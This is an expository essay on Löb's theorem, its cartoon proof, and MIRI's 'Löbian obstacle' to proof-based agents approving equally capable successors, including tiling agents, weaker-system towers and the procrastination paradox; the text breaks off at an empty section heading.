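# Explaining the Löbian obstacle: cartoon guides, primers, and whether the problem belongs only to agents that reason by proof

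## Background: proof, truth and a system's view of itself

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. It limits what a formal system (a set of axioms with fixed rules for drawing conclusions) can prove about its own reliability. Since 2008, people who work on the risks of advanced AI have been explaining it to one another in cartoons, walkthroughs and primers. They do so because they think it bears on the practical question of whether a reasoner can establish that its own reasoning is reliable, and whether it matters if it can't.

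It mostly doesn't matter whether people can vouch for their own judgement, since they go on using it either way. A machine that designs its own replacement may be in a harder position. Suppose it will switch on a successor only after proving that the successor will act well, and suppose the successor reasons exactly as the machine does. Then to prove that the successor's conclusions are right, the machine has to prove that its own are. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that such a machine can't do that, and the difficulty became known as the "Löbian obstacle". Explaining it takes a little arithmetic and some care with the word "proves".

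### Peano arithmetic

Checking a proof in a formal system takes no insight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* makes this part of the definition, requiring that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given line is an axiom and whether it follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A proof is a finite list of lines that passes this check.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which Schwarz (2025) writes out in seven lines in *Logic, Computability and Incompleteness*. Two lines concern only the successor function s, which takes each number to the next: different numbers have different successors, and zero is not the successor of any number. Two more define addition, by x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y), and another two define multiplication similarly. The last line is induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and s(x) has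 it whenever x does, then every number has it. Induction is a template with one axiom for each property the language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but it is still routine to check whether a given sentence is one of them.

This is enough to do sums. The number 1 is s(0) and 2 is s(s(0)), so

1 + 2 = s(0) + s(s(0)) = s(s(0) + s(0)) = s(s(s(0) + 0)) = s(s(s(0))) = 3.

It is also enough to refute wrong ones. If 1 + 2 were 5, three s's in front of a zero would equal five of them. Removing three from each side leaves 0 = s(s(0)), which contradicts the axiom that zero is not a successor. So PA proves 1 + 2 ≠ 5 as well as 1 + 2 = 3. Yudkowsky uses "1 + 2 = 5" as the stock example of a false sum in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, and it is a good example because it is obviously false.

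### Four things that look alike

The sentences of PA are only about numbers. In 1931, Kurt Gödel made it possible to express claims about proofs in PA by giving every formula and every proof a code number. In a simple example from Schwarz, the variables x₁, x₂, x₃, … get the codes 2, 4, 6, …. "Is a variable" then becomes "is even", which arithmetic can express because x is even when x = y + y for some y. The same method, with much more work, turns "this list of lines is a proof of that formula" into a relation between two numbers.

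The notation □C abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of C". The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* warns that this abbreviation is slightly misleading, because □C looks as if it contains C but contains only C's code number.

Now let C be "1 + 2 = 5". Four different things are easy to run together.

- C itself is a string of symbols that makes a claim about one, two and five. It has nothing to do with proofs.
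- The truth of C is a matter of how the numbers are. C is false.
- A proof of C would be a finite list of lines ending in C, something one could print out and check. If PA never contradicts itself, no such list exists, because PA already proves the opposite.
- □C is another string of symbols, far longer than C, which makes a claim about whether a number of a certain complicated kind exists. Like any other sentence it may be true or false, and PA may or may not prove it.

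For PA, □C is true exactly when a proof of C exists. But a proof of C is different from a proof of □C, and a system that has one is not guaranteed in general to have the other. Most mistakes about Löb's theorem come from confusing two things of this kind. Yudkowsky wrote, in the post that accompanied *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, that he first learned to keep such things rigorously apart by studying mathematical logic.

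### Soundness and consistency

A system is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Every sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. But a consistent system can be unsound. For example, a system whose only axiom is "1 + 2 = 5", with none of the rest of arithmetic, can't prove 1 + 2 ≠ 5, so it is consistent even though its axiom is false.

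Even a system that contains all of PA can be wrong without contradicting itself, but the example needs Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so PA is consistent exactly if it does not prove 1 + 2 = 5. The sentence ¬□(1 + 2 = 5), "no number codes a proof that 1 + 2 = 5", therefore expresses the consistency of PA. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it does not prove this sentence, even though it proves that 1 + 2 is not 5.

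*PA is consistent* (Solovay, 2004), a message to a logicians' mailing list, gives an example that separates consistency from soundness. It adds to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent, written □(1 + 2 = 5), where □ still means provability in PA. If the enlarged system, PA*, led to a contradiction, PA alone could refute the new axiom by reductio, and that refutation would prove PA's consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA has no such proof if it is consistent, so PA* is consistent if PA is. But it is unsound, because its new axiom is false.

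PA* proves the falsehood that some number codes a proof of 1 + 2 = 5. For each number that anyone could write down, such as 17 or a billion, it also proves that the number does not code such a proof. These results do not contradict each other, because a contradiction would need a finite proof, and no finite series of checks covers all the numbers.

PA* also proves its own inconsistency, because it contains PA and any contradiction in PA would be a contradiction in PA* too. Yet PA* is consistent. A 2016 post on Oxford University Press's blog points out that adding the true claim that such a system is consistent makes it inconsistent, while adding the false claim that it is inconsistent leaves it consistent. An inconsistent system proves its own consistency, along with everything else. *The Unprovability of Consistency* therefore denies that a system's proof of its own consistency would be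 any reason for confidence, even if one were available.

So Gödel's theorem does not take away a useful reassurance, and it does not make the consistency of PA doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorem is about derivability within one particular system, and that for many systems mathematicians accept conclusive arguments for consistency. Yudkowsky offers a more modest reason to trust PA, which is that everything it has proved so far has turned out to be true. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* say that belief in the consistency of ZFC, a set theory stronger than PA, must likewise be justified from outside the system.

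One can also bring the outside argument into the system by adding "PA is consistent" to PA as an axiom. The new system trivially proves that PA is consistent, but it does not prove its own consistency. Adding that as another axiom starts an endless series of systems, each of which proves the consistency of the ones before it but not its own. A mathematician who finds PA convincing can keep accepting stronger systems in the series for as long as she likes, but a machine whose only beliefs are the theorems of one fixed system can't move beyond that system.

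Soundness is harder to express inside PA than consistency. The language of arithmetic has no formula that means "is true", so no single sentence can mean "everything PA proves is true". The nearest substitute is a template, □C → C ("if PA proves C, then C"), with one instance for each sentence C. *Löb's theorem*, an entry in the online explanatory encyclopedia Arbital, calls PA's failure to prove every instance a "problem of self-trust".

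For the false sum 1 + 2 = 5, the template becomes "if PA proves that 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5". PA disproves 1 + 2 = 5, so within PA this instance is equivalent to ¬□(1 + 2 = 5), which is again the consistency sentence, and by Gödel's theorem PA cannot prove it. PA easily proves the instance for 1 + 2 = 3, because it proves 1 + 2 = 3 outright. Löb's theorem covers all other cases by showing that PA proves □C → C only if it proves C.

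### Three properties of provability

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about □. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had a clumsier set of conditions in a textbook of 1939, and Löb, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, replaced them in his 1955 paper with these:

- Necessitation: if PA proves X, then PA proves □X.
- Provable necessitation: PA proves □X → □□X, for every X.
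- Distribution: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), for every A and B.

Necessitation holds because proofs are checkable. The proof that 1 + 2 = 3, written out in full, is a finite list of lines, and the list has a code number. PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a correct proof of 1 + 2 = 3, so it can also prove that some number does.

Distribution holds because proofs can be joined. Putting a proof of A → B and a proof of A one after the other, then adding B as a last line, gives a proof of B. PA can prove that this always works.

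Provable necessitation takes the most work to prove. It says that the argument for necessitation, which we gave from outside PA two paragraphs ago, also goes through inside PA. *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates that a full proof would take about a dozen pages and, like most accounts, omits it. Texts number the three differently, so names are safer. Sevilla Molina, in *Provability predicate*, also uses "necessitation" for the rule.

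Necessitation applies only when X has been proved, but it is easily misread as X → □X, "whatever is true is provable", which is false. For example, let X be the consistency sentence ¬□(1 + 2 = 5). If PA is consistent, X is true but PA does not prove it, so □X is false.

### MIRI and the explainers

MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to hasten smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky had decided that getting such a system to share human values was a separate problem, and most of the institute's research shifted to it. The institute took its present name in 2013 and spent the next five years on foundational mathematics. MIRI now says the problem is not on track to be solved in time and calls for a stop to AI development. It became interested in self-modifying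 machines because a system that is good at designing AI may rewrite itself or build something better, and assurances about the original system are worth little unless they carry over. Yudkowsky's post with *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* mentions the theorem's connection to self-modification in a single parenthesis, as something that "may be an issue". Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the institute's later technical agenda, gives the subject its own heading, "Vingean reflection", beside decision theory and logical uncertainty. In the introduction that MIRI's *New report* reprints, Patrick LaVictoire explains that Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955, is useful because it shows in simple form the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

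The main explainers, texts that aim to explain the existing result to more readers, are Yudkowsky's cartoon guide (2008), LaVictoire's primer *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (March 2015), *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *Strange Loops* (September 2022).

Two claims about the obstacle need testing. The first is that it arises only because agents are modelled as theorem provers. If so, an agent that relies on something other than proof should be able to approve a successor as capable as itself without meeting the same problem in another form. The second is that efforts to explain the obstacle revealed its dependence on proof. Whether this is true depends on who pointed out the assumption that agents reason by proof, and on whether the original researchers had already stated it.

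## Löb's theorem as the cartoon guide proves it

Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □C → C ("if PA proves C, then C"), then PA proves C. The converse also holds, because once PA has proved C, it can prove that any statement implies C, including □C. So PA proves □C → C exactly when C is one of its theorems.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody had a proof when his cartoon appeared in 2008. A much weaker claim is that if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true. This claim doesn't imply that a proof exists, and it would hold even if the conjecture were false, so long as PA didn't prove the conjecture. Anyone who trusts PA will accept the weaker claim immediately. But by Löb's theorem, if PA proved the weaker claim, it would also prove Goldbach's conjecture.

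In a 2021 essay for Inference, the philosopher Graham Priest explains why this is surprising. If PA is sound, every instance of □C → C is true. But Löb's theorem shows that PA can prove an instance only when it can already prove C, which is when the assurance is least useful.

Löb was answering a question that the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had constructed a sentence that amounts to "I am not provable" and shown that PA, if consistent, does not prove it. Henkin asked about a sentence H that amounts to "I am provable", so that PA proves H ↔ □H. The answer isn't obvious, because H would be true if PA proved it and false if PA didn't, and neither case is contradictory. But PA proves □H → H, which is one half of the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem PA proves H.

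The theorem also yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in a few lines. Let C be a contradiction, written ⊥, and suppose that PA proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥. In classical logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so PA also proves □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves ⊥. So PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. The proof of Löb's theorem doesn't rely on Gödel's second theorem, so this argument isn't circular.

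### The Löb sentence and Santa Claus

The proof in the cartoon depends on a sentence L, the Löb sentence, which amounts to "if L is provable, then C". C can be any sentence, including a false one such as 1 + 2 = 5. One can construct L without believing it or having a proof of it.

PA has no expression for "this sentence", so L has to refer to itself indirectly, and Yudkowsky shows how to do this by substitution. Start with a template that has a gap, marked x:

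*If PA proves the result of putting the quotation of x into the gap in x, then C.*

Now we put the template's quotation into the template's own gap. The resulting sentence is about what this same operation produces, which is the sentence itself. So it amounts to "if PA proves this very sentence, then C", although it contains neither the words "this sentence" nor a full copy of itself.

In arithmetic, code numbers do the work of quotation marks. Let F(x) be the formula "if PA proves the sentence obtained by putting the number x into the formula with code x, then C". F has a code number of its own, say n. Let L be F(n). The formula with code n is F, and putting n into F gives F(n), which is L. PA can do this calculation, so it proves

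L ↔ (□L → C).

Textbooks call the general method the diagonal lemma. L would be enormous if written out in full, because it has to spell out PA's axioms and rules in numerical form.

L resembles a paradoxical sentence, the Santa Claus sentence: "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then if it is true, Santa Claus exists, and we have supposed that it is true, so he exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. The same argument works for any other conclusion. Haskell Curry published a paradox of this form in 1942.

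Replacing "true" with "provable" blocks the argument. Suppose that L is provable. Then PA proves □L → C, and by provable necessitation it also proves □L, so it proves C. In the Santa Claus argument, the truth of the sentence was enough to give us what it claimed. Here, the provability of L gives us only □C, and getting from □C to C requires □C → C, which PA does not prove in general. A commenter on the post *Löb's Lemma* says that the change from truth to provability weakens the sentence too much for it to cause a paradox, and that Löb's theorem describes what happens when someone supplies the missing implication.

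### The ten steps

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff drew the proof as a cartoon because they wanted to see the theorem's truth at a glance. A smiling face stands for PA, so each step has the form "PA proves …". In symbols, the steps are these:

| Step | PA proves | In words | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □L ↔ □(□L → C) | L is provable exactly if "if L is provable, then C" is provable. | Construction of L |
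| 2 | □C → C | If C is provable, then C. | Hypothesis of the theorem |
| 3 | □(□L → C) → (□□L → □C) | If "if L is provable, then C" is provable, and so is "L is provable", then C is provable. | Distribution |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □C) | If L is provable, and "L is provable" is provable too, then C is provable. | Steps 1 and 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | If L is provable, then "L is provable" is provable. | Provable necessitation |
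| 6 | □L → □C | If L is provable, then C is provable. | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → C | If L is provable, then C. | Steps 6 and 2 |
| 8 | □(□L → C) | "If L is provable, then C" is provable. | Step 7 and necessitation |
| 9 | □L | L is provable. | Steps 8 and 1 |
| 10 | C | C. | Steps 9 and 7 |

The steps whose last column lists only earlier steps follow by ordinary logic. Steps 4 and 7 chain conditionals, inferring A → C from A → B and B → C. Step 6 infers A → C from A → B and A → (B → C). Steps 9 and 10 use modus ponens, which infers B from A and A → B. The cartoon's label for step 9 lists only step 1, but a reader pointed out that the step also needs step 8.

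Yudkowsky calls step 1 easy because it follows from how he built L, but the construction only gives a PA proof that L and □L → C are equivalent. Necessitation and distribution then turn this equivalence into the claim that L is provable exactly if □L → C is.

Most of the work up to step 6 doesn't use the hypothesis that PA proves □C → C. Andrew Critch's *Löb's Lemma* splits the proof at step 6 and shows that □L ↔ □C holds with or without that hypothesis. Step 6 gives □L → □C. For the converse, a proof of C becomes a proof of □L → C with one more line, and that gives a proof of L. So L is provable exactly when C is. I think this makes L much less mysterious than it looks in the cartoon.

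Step 7 uses the hypothesis and is equivalent to L, so PA has proved L. Steps 8 and 9 show within PA that L is provable. Since L is the conditional "if L is provable, then C", C follows. If PA proved "if 1 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 1 + 2 = 5", the same ten steps would end with 1 + 2 = 5.

Janis Bailitis (2024) wrote a proof of Löb's theorem for the proof-checking program Isabelle, so the theorem can be checked without relying on the drawings. The proof builds on Lawrence Paulson's earlier formalisation of Gödel's theorems.

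### A proof that 2 = 1

Yudkowsky ended the post with a puzzle that uses the Deduction Theorem, a standard result that if a system proves F with the added assumption H, then the system alone proves H → F. The theorem justifies the common practice of supposing H, deriving F and concluding "if H, then F".

By Löb's theorem, the puzzle goes, whenever we have □C → C we can prove C. So the Deduction Theorem gives

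(□C → C) → C

for every C. Anything of the form (X → Y) → Y implies ¬X → Y, because if X is false then X → Y is true, and Y follows. That leaves ¬□C → C, which means that every statement without a proof is true. There is no proof that 2 = 1. Therefore 2 = 1.

The mistake is in the word "have". Löb's theorem applies when PA proves □C → C without extra assumptions, while the Deduction Theorem is about what PA can prove with an added assumption. Combining them requires a proof of C from PA plus the assumption □C → C, and the ten steps don't provide one.

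We can check this by repeating the steps with step 2 as only an assumption. Steps 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are still theorems of PA. Step 7, □L → C, uses step 2, so we have now proved it only in PA plus the assumption. Step 8 is the statement that *PA* proves □L → C, which doesn't follow. Necessitation lets us go from "PA proves X" to "PA proves □X", but not from "PA plus an assumption proves X" to "PA plus the assumption proves □X", because □ still refers to proofs in PA alone. Yudkowsky confirmed in the comments that the answer he had in mind was "8".

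*Löb's Lemma* points out that the consistency sentence, which earlier refuted "whatever is true is provable", also shows that necessitation fails here. If this sentence, X, is added to PA as an assumption, PA plus X proves X. If necessitation applied, PA plus X would also prove □X. But if PA is sound, PA plus X proves only truths, so it cannot prove □X, which is false.

The same example refutes the puzzle's formula directly. When C is 2 = 1, the assumption □C → C is equivalent to the consistency of PA. The formula would then mean that the consistency of PA implies 2 = 1, but adding a true assumption to a sound system can't make 2 = 1 provable.

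Changing □ to refer to proofs in PA plus the assumption makes necessitation legitimate in step 8 but invalidates step 7, which then requires "if PA plus the assumption proves C, then C". The assumption concerns only what PA proves. Rearranging the proof doesn't help either. *The Unprovability of Consistency* proves L first and then applies necessitation to L, but its proof of L also uses the hypothesis, so the same problem arises if the hypothesis is only assumed, not proved.

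There is a correct formula close to the one in the puzzle:

□(□C → C) → □C.

It means that if PA proves □C → C, then PA proves C. This is Löb's theorem expressed inside PA, and PA proves it. *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives it as the characteristic axiom of GL, the modal logic of provability named for Gödel and Löb. When C is 2 = 1, the formula becomes "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 2 = 1", which is Gödel's second theorem again. No absurdity follows, because no rule lets us remove the boxes.

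### Can a system assert its own soundness?

In the post, Yudkowsky introduces the theorem as showing that a mathematical system can't assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent. The cartoon includes the words "in general", which the post leaves out. The simplification is understandable, but the missing words matter.

The summary is right if asserting soundness means proving □C → C for every sentence C. If PA proved □C → C when C is 1 + 2 = 5, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 1 + 2 = 5. PA would then be inconsistent, because it already proves 1 + 2 ≠ 5.

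If it means proving □C → C for some particular C, the summary is wrong. PA proves □C → C when C is 1 + 2 = 3 or any of PA's infinitely many other theorems, and this poses no risk to its consistency. If PA neither proves nor refutes C, it can't prove □C → C, because by Löb's theorem it would then also prove C. Proving □C → C would make PA inconsistent only if PA refutes C.

This exception has limited use. Yudkowsky gives the example of simple sums of the form X + Y = Z. PA can't prove itself sound for this class, even though it gets each sum right, because the class includes false statements such as 1 + 2 = 5. He concludes that PA can't prove itself sound for any important class of statements. I think that's fair, because PA can do so only for classes made up entirely of its own theorems.

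The word "own" matters as well. Just as one can add the consistency of PA to PA as an axiom, one can add every instance of □C → C, with □ still referring to proofs in the original PA. If PA is sound, so is the enlarged system, but it asserts the soundness of PA and not of itself. To assert its own soundness, its □ must cover proofs that use the new axioms, and then a contradiction follows quickly:

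- □⊥ → ⊥ is one of the new axioms.
- □(□⊥ → ⊥) follows by necessitation.
- □⊥ follows by □(□C → C) → □C.
- ⊥ follows from the first and third lines.

Necessitation is legitimate here, unlike in the puzzle, because the box now covers the axiom in question.

Priest does not think this settles the matter. He argues in *Inference* that if every instance of □C → C is true, and an axiom system is meant to capture the truths of its subject, we should want a system that proves them all. Some systems do this by using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything else. The proof of Löb's theorem fails in them because modus ponens fails. These systems prove every truth of arithmetic, but they also prove some contradictions, so they don't refute the summary. They suggest that inconsistency might be tolerable, although modus ponens seems to me a lot to give up for self-trust.

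### Critch's request for an easier proof

Even with the steps written out, it's hard to explain why the proof works without mentioning L. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use a version of the theorem to predict how programs that read each other's code will behave. They say their proof may be unsatisfying because its self-referential sentence is abstract and hard to relate to the programs. As an open problem, they ask whether a whole proof could refer to itself instead. Such a proof would begin by stating that it is a proof of C, infer □C from this, apply the hypothesis □C → C, and conclude C.

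Critch repeated the request in November 2022 in *Open technical problem*, this time with a new cartoon in mind. He calls Yudkowsky's guide the best attempt he has seen to make the theorem intuitive, but "still quite confusing", and blames the Löb sentence. He observes that people are used to documents that refer to themselves, but that sentences that refer only to themselves are rare. He wants a proof modeled on a quine, a computer program that prints its own source code, and estimates that he could find one himself in about three months.

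Yudkowsky first asked whether the plan proved too much. If the opening lines reach □C without using the hypothesis, they would seem to work for any C, including false ones. Critch answered that the opening line would have to contain a compressed copy of the whole proof, including the hypothesis. Another commenter then showed that replacing "this proof" with "the usual proof of Löb's theorem" makes the plan work. Yudkowsky objected that this wouldn't make the cartoon simpler, since attentive readers would notice the circularity and have to work through the usual proof first. Critch agreed, as he wanted a self-referential proof that didn't assume Löb's theorem.

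More generally, a proof can't begin by checking each of its own lines, because the check would need at least as many lines as the whole proof, and the proof has further lines after the check. It has to refer to itself through some shorter recipe, much as L does. One commenter argued that any such recipe would turn out to be the standard proof's machinery moved elsewhere. Critch accepted that a new proof would need much of the same machinery and might well be longer, but still thought it worth having for readers who find self-referential sentences strange.

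His own next attempt, *Löb's Lemma*, still uses such a sentence, L. It proves □L ↔ □C separately, then derives Löb's theorem in six lines. *A proof of inner Löb's theorem*, another short retelling, also begins with a Löb sentence, and its author admits not understanding the construction well enough to explain it. Payor's lemma, a related result about cooperation between programs, needs no self-referential sentence, but it starts from a different hypothesis, so it isn't the proof Critch asked for.

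## The Löbian obstacle: why a proof-based agent cannot approve its equal

LaVictoire's primer introduces the obstacle with an imaginary machine, Deep Thought 1.0, which takes an action only after proving that the action will do more good than harm. It could build Deep Thought 2.0, a better reasoner with the same goals and the same rule about proofs, but first it has to prove that doing so will turn out well. That depends on what 2.0 will do, which 1.0 can't work out in advance because 2.0 is better at deduction.

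It seems that 1.0 shouldn't have to. If 2.0 has the right goals, acts only on proofs and never proves anything false, then whatever it does will be good. Deep Thought 1.0 can check the first two conditions by reading 2.0's code. The third is the problem, because LaVictoire claims that 1.0 can prove 2.0's deductions reliable only if 1.0's own deductions are unreliable.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the general model in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build a successor with the same properties, which will build another, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* is about how the original agent can trust that the later ones will still have goals like its own.

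In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein explains why a machine might need proof before it acts. An AI that improves itself might go through billions of rewrites, and its goals have to survive all of them. She says a risk below one in 100 billion at each rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance of success. Nobody can get that kind of confidence from experiments, since the question is how the AI will behave once it is far more capable than anything available for testing. Formally verified proof is the only method she knows of that could provide it. She also calls the proof-based agent a toy model and expects any practical AI to reason with probabilities.

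### From "proved" to "true"

In the model, a parent agent wants to achieve a goal G and considers building a child. Both reason in the same formal system T, which contains PA and some axioms about the world. The child takes an action b only if it finds a proof in T that b leads to G. (The full rule also lets it act on a proof that nothing important will change.) If C(b) stands for "b leads to G", the parent's argument for building the child has three lines:

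1. If the child takes b, then □C(b).
2. If □C(b), then C(b).
3. So if the child takes b, then C(b).

The parent can prove line 1 by inspecting the part of the child's code that checks proofs. It needs to know line 3. Line 2 lets it infer "b is good" from "the child proved that b is good", and is □C → C with C(b) in place of C. The parent needs line 2 for every action b that the child might take.

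By Löb's theorem, T proves □C(b) → C(b) only if it proves C(b), so the parent has line 2 only for actions that it can prove good without any help from the child. To have line 2 for all actions, the parent would have to prove that everything the child could do leads to G, including the things the child would refuse to do. Fallenstein points out that line 2 still looks reasonable, because the designers trust proofs in T, or they would have given the AI some other system, and it seems the AI should trust those proofs too.

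The parent can't even use this argument to rule out actions it knows are bad. If T refutes C(b), line 2 amounts to the claim that T is consistent, as it did for 1 + 2 = 5 in PA, and T can't prove this claim if it is true. So even after proving that b leads to disaster, the parent can't conclude from the child's rule that the child won't take b.

A small game shows the harm this can do. An endless line of agents, all reasoning in PA, take turns. Each can quit, explode or continue. Quitting earns 0, exploding loses 10, and both end the game. Continuing earns 1 for the first agent, 1/2 for the second, 1/4 for the third and so on, and passes the turn to the next agent. Each agent wants the highest total from its own turn onwards, so they should all continue, which is worth 2 to the first agent. Each one searches for a proof that some action guarantees some payoff, trying higher payoffs first,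 and takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

Now suppose that the second agent's search begins with the claim that exploding earns more than −10. This is false, so the agent will find no proof of it if PA is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would find one and explode. The first agent can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the second won't explode. If it continues, it can guarantee only 1 − 10 = −9, so it quits and takes 0, even though the second agent would never have exploded.

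If every agent's search begins with a suitable claim about continuing, they all continue with the help of Löb's theorem. So these agents can sometimes trust one another, but whether they do depends on the order in which their searches happen to list the options.

### The Vingean principle

The parent would not need line 2 if it worked out each of the child's actions and proved that each one leads to G. But then it would already have done all of the child's thinking, and there would be little reason to build the child. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule this out with the Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which requires the parent to approve the child without predicting its particular actions.

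Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers concluded, with good reason, from how it searched possible continuations that it would try to win and would be good at it, though they didn't foresee how its games would go. In the formal model, the principle becomes a rule that the parent may refer to the child's actions only inside a quantifier, as in "for every action b that the child takes, b leads to G", without specifying which actions these are.

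Because of Löb's theorem, the parent can approve actions it has evaluated itself, but it can't approve the general method the child uses to evaluate actions. The parent's own evaluation of those actions is almost exactly what the principle forbids it to rely on.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) separates this difficulty from ordinary uncertainty about the world. Its agent has a default action and a clever component, the suggester, which the agent doesn't fully trust. The suggester may propose a different action, but it must prove that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A verifier checks the proof, and if the proof fails, the agent takes the default action. The suggester doesn't have to be reliable, because a bad suggestion won't come with a valid proof.

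To approve a successor of the same design, this agent needs an accurate description of what the rewrite does and must know that the successor's default is no worse than its own. Both are assumptions about the world, and the paper grants them. The remaining assumption is that whatever the successor proves is true. If the agent could prove this about its own system, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that no possible action is worse than the default it chose for its successor.

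### Building weaker children

The parent can approve a child that uses a weaker system. Let PA+1 be PA with added axioms to the effect that whatever PA proves is true. PA+2 adds the same axioms about PA+1, and PA+3 adds them about PA+2. The axioms cover general claims as well as single sentences, so PA+1 has the axiom "for every n, if PA proves that n has this property, then n has it" for each property the language can express.

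A parent that reasons in PA+3 can approve a child that reasons in PA+2, because line 2 is now "if PA+2 proves C(b), then C(b)", which is an axiom of PA+3. In the same way, the child can approve a grandchild in PA+1, and the grandchild can approve a great-grandchild in PA. But PA has no axioms about the soundness of any system as strong as itself, so the great-grandchild can't use this argument to approve another agent like itself. It can still build machines simple enough for it to predict.

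Fallenstein and Soares start from ZFC instead of PA and give the example of an agent seven levels up, which can rewrite itself seven times. An agent that starts a million levels up can rewrite itself a million times.

Infinite levels don't help either. The ordinals extend counting past the finite numbers, and the first one after 0, 1, 2, … is ω. The system PA+ω has all the axioms of PA+1, PA+2 and so on, so a parent that uses it can approve a child at any finite level. But it has to choose one, and if it chooses level one billion, its descendants have a billion steps left. Starting higher only delays this choice. A parent at ω + ω might build a child at ω + 5, whose descendants would reach ω five steps later and then have to choose a finite level. Every descending sequence of ordinals ends, however high it starts, so the parent can't secure an endless line of descendants this way.

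Each step down also loses some mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new ones after each cut. Every strategy eventually kills every hydra. For any particular height, PA proves this for hydras of that height, but it doesn't prove it for all heights at once. PA+1 does, because it can show that PA has a proof for each height, and its extra axioms let it conclude that what PA proves is true. So a parent that reasons in PA+1 might take an action that works only if every hydra dies, while its child, which reasons in PA, would have to refuse.

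Deep Thought 1.0 was supposed to build a better reasoner than itself, but this method only lets it approve a worse one.

### Assuming consistency, or stacking proofs

Deep Thought 1.0 acts only on an unconditional proof that an action is good. When 1.0 and 2.0 use the same system, 1.0 can easily prove that 2.0 is reliable *if 1.0 is*, which may seem enough for practical purposes. But 1.0 can't act on that conditional proof unless somebody changes its rule. Suppose the new rule lets it act on a proof of "if my system is consistent, then b leads to G".

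The result depends on what "my system" includes. If it includes the new assumption, the system proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent and proves everything, including that every action is good. If "my system" means only PA, there is no contradiction. But then the agent is in effect using a stronger system, PA plus "PA is consistent", and so is any child with the same rule. To approve the child, the agent has to prove that any action this stronger system proves good is in fact good. Löb's theorem applies to the stronger system too, so the agent still cannot approve the child.

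Another idea starts from the fact that the designers trust T even if the agent can't. They could tell the agent to accept an action if T proves it safe, or if T proves that T proves it safe, or at any greater depth. If the child then takes b, the parent knows that T proves the following:

*b is safe, or there is some depth k at which T proves that b is safe.*

The parent needs this statement itself, or one like it with a different depth, but it has only the claim that T *proves* the statement. To remove "T proves", it again needs □C → C. A system can prove that a suitable k exists when none does, just as Solovay's PA* proves that a proof of 1 + 2 = 5 exists.

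A shorter version of this rule is worse, because an agent using it would approve any action at all. It calls an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves it acceptable. For any action b, T can prove from this definition that if T proves b acceptable, then b is acceptable. That is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so T proves b acceptable, even though the definition seems to require eventually arriving at an action that really is safe. The sentence "b is acceptable" works like Henkin's "I am provable".

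Leaving the problem to the AI could be risky, even if a machine able to design its own successor would be better at this than people are. A machine of roughly human ability might find a makeshift solution that changes its successor's goals. The successor might then be clever enough to solve the problem properly, and it would preserve the wrong goals from then on.

### Putting things off for ever

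The most direct fix is to add an axiom that successors with the same system are always right. This makes the system inconsistent, as the previous section showed. That objection is rather abstract, but Fallenstein and Soares describe what such an agent might do.

The agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or it can wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. It trusts its own future proofs, so it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases and that it is fine to wait. At the next step it reasons the same way. It waits forever, and nobody presses the button. Yudkowsky calls this the procrastination paradox.

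An agent that reasons in ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox. It can't prove that its future self will be right, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the paradox. I'd go further, since the agent's refusal to trust itself is a mistake in some cases but right in this one. Any repair has to let the agent approve good successors without letting it procrastinate.

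### The guarded tower

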